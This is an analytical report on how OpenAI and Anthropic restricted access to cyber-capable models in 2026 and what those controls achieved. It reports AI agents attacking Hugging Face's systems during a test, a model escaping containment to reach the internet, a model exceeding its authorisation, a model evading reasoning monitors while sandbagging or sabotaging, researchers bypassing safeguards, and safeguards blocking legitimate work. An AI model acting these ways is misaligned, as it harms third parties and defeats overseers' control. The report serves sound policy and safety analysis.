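OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, in stages from 3 September 2026. It went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, the company's programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and API developers would follow "in the coming days". They would get the same model without its most advanced cybersecurity functions, which OpenAI reserved for a small group of alpha testers. The staggered start frustrated users, and Altman apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

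### The evidence for a Critical rating

OpenAI's Critical level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves. It also covers any model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write exploits for known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used much less text. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

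Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built one chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. OpenAI notes that its published benchmark results come from Astra with the looser safeguards of Daybreak Blue, the lower of the programme's two tiers. The results therefore indicate what a vetted defender might get from the model, which is more than an ordinary subscriber would get.

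### What the public version refuses

With its standard safeguards, Astra can still review code for flaws, write patches and help plan a system's defences. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably than earlier models did, and uses classifiers and later monitoring as further checks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own collection of jailbreaks, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but still failed to refuse about one in 12.

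OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two subscribers on the same plan could therefore get different answers to the same question. The overview doesn't explain how OpenAI decides which users to flag.

OpenAI expected these safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. It warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

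### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Daybreak had grown out of Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme OpenAI began in February. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers on 10 August, when many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue as general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, for uses such as authorised penetration testing and writing exploits.

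Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and log in with a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present. They can no longer log in with a password or with a code sent by email or text message. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to meet these requirements. Organisations apply much as they did in June, and one of their administrators must submit the application. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval for individuals or organisations.

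After approval, an administrator must still turn Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. In the Codex app, users must also switch it on before making a request. A programmer can therefore keep the standard safeguards for everyday work and loosen them only for a security test. This limits accidents, but anyone who takes over the account can use the same switch.

What each tier unlocks depends on the model. At the end of November, the main rules were:

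| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
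| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

On 1 September, OpenAI had said that Blue users would get Astra for advanced cybersecurity work once the alpha testers had tried it. Nearly three months later, according to OpenAI, only Blue users inside organisations that also had Red approval could get this access. Individuals couldn't apply for Red, though OpenAI says some may have it as an exception. Most independent researchers therefore couldn't get looser safeguards on Astra or on either GPT-6.2 model, even after verifying their identity.

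The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage. Attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, without applying for access. The complaint is strongest for tasks where those models outperform GPT-6 Sol, because Blue users could already get GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals.

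### The conditions on GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training in finding vulnerabilities, testing how attackers could exploit them and developing fixes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of attacking remote targets, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI says it also beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI was therefore restricting access to a model with greater skill as well as looser safeguards.

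The model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. OpenAI's researchers also used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of Linux. The Vanguard USA reports that this search cost $1.2 million. If that sum covers only the Linux work, each vulnerability cost about $1,270, which many criminal groups could afford.

Before an organisation with Red approval can use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI must approve it separately for the model and verify its security setup. To use the model through the API, the organisation must create a dedicated project with Daybreak Red turned on and use that project's key. OpenAI also requires an allowlist of the network addresses from which requests may come, so a stolen key won't work from any other address. The allowlist doesn't prevent misuse by an employee or by someone who has already broken into the organisation's network.

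Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) can qualify, but they have to set up Private Safety Processing, a system that compares a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Approval for Daybreak does not include ZDR, which customers must arrange separately. Since only a small group seems to have had Private Safety Processing in late November, some ZDR customers may have had to wait for it.

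Even approved users face some limits. SiliconANGLE reported in August that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber not to look for weak points in production systems, the live systems a business depends on. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation and checks that block high-risk assistance.

A test by Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, suggests why OpenAI kept such limits. Dragos tested a cyber-permissive OpenAI model on a mock power plant, giving it almost no information. On its own, the model distinguished the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's protective relays, which cut the power during a fault. A utility would want to know about both flaws before an attacker did. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer but had not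 done so by the end of November.

### Anthropic's access programmes in autumn 2026

Anthropic continued to release a public and a restricted version of each new Mythos-class model. Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. In November, Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Companies that want a Mythos model must ask their Anthropic representative.

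Two other programmes serve people whose legitimate work triggers the safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* outlines both:

| Route | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Is ZDR possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Users whose work has a legitimate defensive purpose | Opus 4.8 and, for organisations already using it through the programme, Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions | Yes, with Opus 5 |
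| Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations that do legitimate life sciences research and pass verification | Anthropic's most capable models for internal research and development | It depends on the model |
| Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Partners Anthropic approves | The strongest models with fewer safeguards | No |

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, but in early November it still wasn't available in the Cyber Verification Program. Verified defenders could use either Opus 5.5 with its standard cyber safeguards or the older model with looser ones. Daybreak Blue users faced much the same choice between Astra and GPT-6 Sol. Both companies had thus created a middle tier in which verified users got looser safeguards, but only on models that were no longer the most capable.

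The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to the most capable models without making them wait for the next generation. It is open only to organisations and covers only their internal research. A drug company that also wants zero data retention (ZDR) has to check which model it will get, because Anthropic's temporary ZDR offer excludes the Mythos models.

The public Fable 5.2 still passed some work to weaker models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's note that Fable 5.2's results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model.

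### From restricted to general release

Google also began with restricted access when it announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, as Business Today reported. Its cloud service separately offers a restricted cyber version of Argon. This makes it possible to compare the start of general access at three companies:

| Model | Restricted release | General release | Interval |
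|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-level models | April 2026, as Mythos Preview | 9 June, as Fable 5 | About two months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Promised "in the coming days" | Probably days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September | No confirmed date | Unknown |

The intervals seem to be getting shorter, and the next OpenAI release fits this pattern. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released both models to paying users and API developers on the same day, 17 November. Both are at the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

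But the companies waited for different reasons. Anthropic wanted better safeguards before it released a Mythos-level model to the public, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. A faster release could mean that safeguards had improved, that the government had applied less pressure, or that the company was more worried about its competitors. Four models are too few to tell which explanation is right. The first row also compares two models, Mythos Preview and Fable 5, that differ in more than their safeguards.

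The table leaves out delays that came before any outside release. OpenAI had already held Astra back for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, so its few days of restricted access greatly understate the total delay. The table also leaves out models that never reached the public. Their restrictions are the longest and haven't ended, so omitting them makes restriction look shorter than it is.

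General release often left a model's most dangerous functions restricted. On 30 November, 88 days after Astra's first release, Blue users outside Red-approved organisations still couldn't get Astra with fewer cyber refusals. The Mythos models were still available only to approved partners. The intervals are therefore a poor measure of how long a defender without special approval has to wait for the full capability.

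### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of vetting

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do.

Vetting users does very little to stop a model from taking harmful actions that its user didn't request. Suppose a hospital asks a model to test its own network, and the model breaks into a supplier's server because that makes the task easier. The hospital is honest, its identity is real and its request is lawful, so it would have passed every check. Restricted access may increase the danger, because vetted defenders get looser safeguards and are likely to connect the model to real networks and security tools.

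OpenAI had seen this kind of failure in July, when its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. It later built simulations of that incident in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. Without the safeguards used in its public products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Cyber avoided an out-of-scope target in 99.93% of similar tests without special safety instructions, and in all of them with those instructions. At the 99.93% rate, 100,000 runs would produce about 70 violations.

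After its own containment failed again on 20 September, it was reasonable for OpenAI not to rely on customers to isolate a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, even if it chose only a few who agreed to do so. They would have had to contain a model that OpenAI itself had struggled to control. In the September failure, a model in training used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

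OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after that report, so subscribers waited about seven weeks longer for a new version of Astra than they might have.

### Where access limits fit among OpenAI's safeguards

On 18 November, the day after the GPT-6.2 release, OpenAI described its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It lists model alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. The list covers a model's whole life from training onwards. It does not include deciding who may use a model, which is useful only once the model has customers.

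OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during research. After the Hugging Face incident, it rebuilt its internal research systems so that the environments for training frontier models have no live internet connection, and it added several more barriers around them. It can also halt output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to do so. The order takes effect in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no off switch.

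OpenAI has to loosen the model's isolation once its own staff start using it. They may connect the model to the internet, the company's code and its internal messaging service, Slack, because it would be much less useful without them. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and on monitoring and blocking the model's actions, for instance to stop it from sending sensitive information to an unauthorised destination. The company also asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and concedes that this slows releases.

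Outside customers add the risk of deliberate misuse, which is addressed by access limits and classifiers that check users' requests. Separate classifiers detect misconduct by the model itself. OpenAI applies this misalignment monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools. The classifiers check the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then be able to review the action and continue, but API users don't have that option.

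This monitoring is useful only if the model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra could control that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to hide. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. But the lower count is hard to interpret, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may also raise fewer flags if the model writes less about its misconduct.

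Outside assessors may be able to settle some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether the existing safeguards would detect it. The same week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

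## What the controls achieved and what they cost

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. Nobody can count the attacks this prevented, but outsiders can partly check how many flaws defenders found and fixed, which makes the project the best evidence so far on whether restricted access works.

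Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

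The partners produced these figures and Anthropic published them. Mozilla's figure is the most informative because it includes the repairs. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed by then.

### Patches for open-source software

More is known about open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. When the model reports a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers have asked to receive everything at once, so Anthropic sends them the findings without this check.

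A mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves Anthropic's public count from May. Anthropic (2026) last updated the same dashboard on 2 November, by which time it also covered flaws found by other Claude models:

| Anthropic's count | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
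| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Patching did not keep pace with discovery. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 149 reports a week, while the maintainers released about 23 patches a week. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Roughly 28,000 more candidates had not yet been reviewed or reported.

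The backlog looks somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some describe flaws that don't exist. Many were also recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledges a real shortage of people to check and repair flaws. In May, several maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

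Some teams were much faster. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the maintainers of aiohttp, a networking tool for Python programmers, wrote and merged eight security fixes within hours. Companies repairing their own code also had an easier time. According to Anthropic, customers of its Claude Security product used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.7, so access to Mythos was not the main constraint on these repairs.

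### Real bugs that weren't always vulnerabilities

Anthropic keeps a public ledger in which each finding first appears as a hash, a fingerprint computed from its details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, outsiders can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed them. The ledger let VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, check the results.

In June, VulnCheck found 27 flaws marked as fixed. Its researcher Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 in September, when Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports his November count of 217, against 629 on the dashboard. VulnCheck and Anthropic almost agree on how many flaws Anthropic had reported, but differ on how many were fixed. Timing may explain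 part of the difference, because Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only after its disclosure window closes. Even on the higher count, seven in eight reports had not yet led to a patch.

Garrity also found that 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn 419 entries. He thought this cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were valid. Most of the conflict arises because Anthropic counts a bug as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. The figure therefore measures how often the model finds a real bug, not how often a report was worth a maintainer's time.

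Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. By May, reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them. In September, Garrity compared the ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

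The maintainers of curl, a program that a great deal of other software uses to transfer data, published a detailed account of what such reports are like to receive. They enrolled in OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October to send projects its findings without human review. In early November they received 45 reported vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

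| Verdict of the curl maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Bug with no security impact | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The model had identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, or 91%, close to the rate Anthropic claims. But only 11% were vulnerabilities by the standards of the curl project, which had recently made them stricter. Following the recommendation in the one completely wrong report would have introduced the flaw it described. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought the reports were high in quality but far too long, and that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

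Curl may be an unusually hard target because many people had already searched it with AI tools. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner in 48 projects. By Anthropic's account, 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

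### Attacks during 2026

The repairs were supposed to reduce successful attacks, but it is too early to tell whether they did. Garrity said on an Open Source Security (2026) podcast in August that attackers were not exploiting more vulnerabilities each year, although the number of published ones was far higher. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in November that software makers and researchers had registered about 95,000 vulnerabilities that year. The US government's list of exploited flaws included only around 200 of them.

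These figures could mean that defenders fixed the dangerous flaws in time, that attackers had little use for most of the flaws, or that attackers had not yet obtained models able to exploit them. The figures are also weak evidence about Glasswing specifically. By November 2026, Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes that year, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Much of the increase is attributed to AI tools, some of which were not restricted.

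A patch also protects only the people who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developer repaired, then attack anyone still using the old one. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google's security teams found at least one operation that no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. Anthropic's 629 open-source patches are therefore the most that could have reached users by November, as far as the company knew.

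TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an approach that depends less on speed. Anthropic used Claude to look for code that was needlessly exposed to strangers, such as experimental features that run before a user logs in. It found 4,500 lines of such code in OpenSSH, which people use to control computers remotely. The maintainers then changed the program so that someone who hasn't logged in can no longer reach about 20% of its code. This protects against undiscovered flaws in that code, so it may be a better use of a temporary lead than patching flaws one at a time.

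### How well the safeguards and monitoring worked

The best independent evidence on safeguards comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its researchers got past the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in hours, and those of Fable 5 on longer tasks in days. Both companies' safeguards could therefore delay a skilled team but not stop it.

The British results and the praise Anthropic reported from the US testing centre CAISI could both be accurate, because a safeguard can be far better than its predecessors and still fail against experts. On 22 May, 18 days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic still considered every company's safeguards too weak for such a model.

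Safeguards that take an expert a few hours to bypass are still a real obstacle compared with those on open-weight models. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or other offensive work. An attacker who can't get past a classifier may therefore settle for a weaker model without effective safeguards.

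There is much less evidence about log retention, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many cases of misuse it detected only through stored requests. The number of banned accounts would not show this, since a classifier or an outside tip may have exposed many of them. It would be more useful to know how many attackers got every request past the real-time checks and were caught later.

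### The attack on Hugging Face

The controls on customers could not have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during a test. There was no outside user to vet, no customer request to redirect to a weaker model, and no customer log to retain, although records of the agents' activity could help explain the attack afterwards. Restricted access can't remove this risk, because a developer has to run a model to test it, even if no customer ever uses it.

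### A head start of four to seven months

Vetted defenders lose their advantage once attackers can download a comparable model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

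AISI used two kinds of test. One consisted of 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. The other used simulated networks. The main one required 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The researchers then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and compared release dates:

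| Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Test | Gap | Cost, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate tasks | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 per task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Separate tasks | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months | About $46 and $85 per run |

AISI has less confidence in the network result, which rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. The researchers made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

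If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November. AISI warns against this kind of prediction, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps it had seen and open models might take longer to match them. The later test of Kimi K3 supports the warning. The model did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

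The lead over other closed models was much shorter. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Ordinary customers could use GPT-5.5 by early May, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. From then on, defenders outside Glasswing could use a strong model, and it was mainly OpenAI's safeguards that kept attackers from doing the same.

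Even seven months is a short time to repair software. By industry convention, a maintainer usually has 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, and users need more time to install the patch. If a flaw were reported on the first day of a four-month head start and the maintainer took the full 90 days, users would have about a month to install the patch. A flaw that waits three months for review may still be unpatched when the head start ends, and another researcher may find it in the meantime. Hackaday quotes the OpenSSH developers, who had seen others independently find several flaws that AI tools had already found.

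AISI's estimate can't be applied to biology, because the institute tested only cyber skills and says its results support no conclusions about other capabilities. In its wider report on AI trends, AISI uses outside data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but that figure doesn't measure dangerous biological skills either. Open models might catch up more slowly in biology than in hacking. Every developer wants its model to program well, and programming skills carry over to hacking. But a developer can leave hazardous virology out of the training data without harming most of its business.

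A head start would also help defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but nothing comparable protects people from a new virus, so even a year's lead might leave them exposed. This makes it harder to justify a temporary restriction as time to prepare defenses, and the case for one has to rest more on keeping the capability away from people who would misuse it.

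### Lost work

Nobody seems to have measured how many hours security staff or biologists lose to blocked requests. Anthropic reports interruptions in under 5% of sessions across all its users, and the developers' tests on biology questions count blocked answers. Neither shows whether a researcher reworded the question in a minute or abandoned a project. A good study would compare how quickly and how well researchers complete similar tasks with and without the safeguards.

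Without such a study, the loss to users who are refused access can be estimated only roughly, by comparing the model they were refused with the best alternative. A security researcher whom every major developer refuses can still use an open-weight model, which AISI's results suggest would perform about as well as a leading closed model from several months earlier, and at a lower price. The researcher then loses the difference in performance between the refused model and the open one, plus the time spent switching. The loss may be larger in biology if open models are further behind there.

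People also spend time working around safeguards. Forrester predicted that the first document that security teams shared about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts for getting around its fallback. If honest professionals circulate such lists, attackers can learn from them, and the developer will find it harder to tell the two groups apart in its logs.

The burden on open-source maintainers is easier to see. Anthropic saved money and time by not reviewing its 45 reports to curl, which left the reviewing to volunteers. The curl team first had to turn the reports into separate issues, which Stenberg spread over several days to spare his colleagues. Maintainers then assessed each one and often had to write the fix themselves, because the suggested patches were usually not good enough. When Stenberg wrote about it, 11 of the bugs were still outstanding.

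### Who was left outside

Anthropic (2026) named 11 partners when it announced Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All are based in the United States, and all but the Linux Foundation are large companies. The wider group had about 50 members. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June.

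Organisations outside the United States had a further disadvantage that summer, because the US government let selected American organisations return to Mythos 5 first. A foreign hospital or power company could meet all of Anthropic's requirements and still have to wait for the US government to allow it access.

To use Mythos Preview, small firms had to be selected and had to pay more than twice what later models cost. Forrester thought that requiring both approval and "a hefty wallet" had widened the cybersecurity divide between rich and poor organisations.

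Open-source maintainers were partly represented through the Linux Foundation, but that didn't always give them direct access. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that Stenberg was supposed to get access to Mythos Preview, but there were problems setting it up and someone else ran the test for him. The model reported five flaws, according to Garrity, and the curl team confirmed one as a vulnerability.

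OSS Scanner offers a way around the vetting problem. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* reports that Anthropic runs its strongest models, including Mythos, and sends maintainers only the results. Anthropic can check that an applicant maintains the project, but it can't check an anonymous user's claim to own the code they ask a model to search for vulnerabilities. A dishonest maintainer would learn about flaws in one project but couldn't direct the model at anyone else's.

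The service still favours established projects. Anthropic looks for software that matters to infrastructure and users' security, maintained by teams that already keep up with serious reports and have time for more. A single volunteer with a long backlog is unlikely to qualify, even if thousands of companies depend on the code. The rule is a sensible way to avoid unread reports, but it excludes some of the projects that need help most. Those projects need someone to write and test patches more than they need another scan.

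### Should chosen defenders go first?

Anthropic argues for restricted access on the grounds that other companies would soon build similar models, possibly without adequate safeguards, and that hacking would then become much cheaper. The organisations that maintain the most widely used software should therefore have time to repair it first. Their repairs also protect people who will never be given access, as Mozilla's 271 fixes do for everyone who updates Firefox.

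In June, the security expert Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about that, restricting Mythos gave defenders little advantage, because attackers could find the same flaws with a public model.

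Anthropic accepts that public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them. AISI's tests support the claim about exploitation, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete attacks on both of AISI's simulated networks. The tests don't directly compare how many flaws different models find. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe flaws that users haven't patched, but it could have published how many of the first 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed, because that total wouldn't help an attacker.

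Forrester's more basic objection is that Anthropic decides how strict the safeguards are for security teams everywhere "without any real public governance structure". Choosing the partners gives it similar power. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access may have helped them against smaller competitors as well as against attackers. Garrity adds that the work of sorting reports is shifting to the open-source maintainers Glasswing promised to help.

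Anthropic can reply that it quadrupled the number of partners within two months, gave maintainers free scans and subscriptions, and released tools that work with its public models. These measures only partly address the complaint about maintainers, because more scanning produces more reports. Anthropic also wants regulation that sets the same rules for all developers releasing frontier models, but until that exists, it still decides who gets access.

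Indirect protection has limits too. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but nobody at Microsoft will examine the hospital's own booking system or notice that the hospital left a database open to the internet. The hospital needs a capable model of its own, or a supplier that has one, to find those problems.

How much this matters depends on how long the excluded defenders have to wait. Anthropic's public Mythos-class models generally blocked requests to find vulnerabilities until Fable 5.1 arrived at the start of September, nearly five months after Glasswing began. AISI estimated that open-weight models took about that long to catch up. Smaller defenders could use GPT-5.5 in the meantime, and open models seem to have needed longer than usual to match Mythos Preview. But if defenders waited this long and open models caught up at their usual pace, a small company would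 get the tool for checking its own code at about the same time as its attackers.
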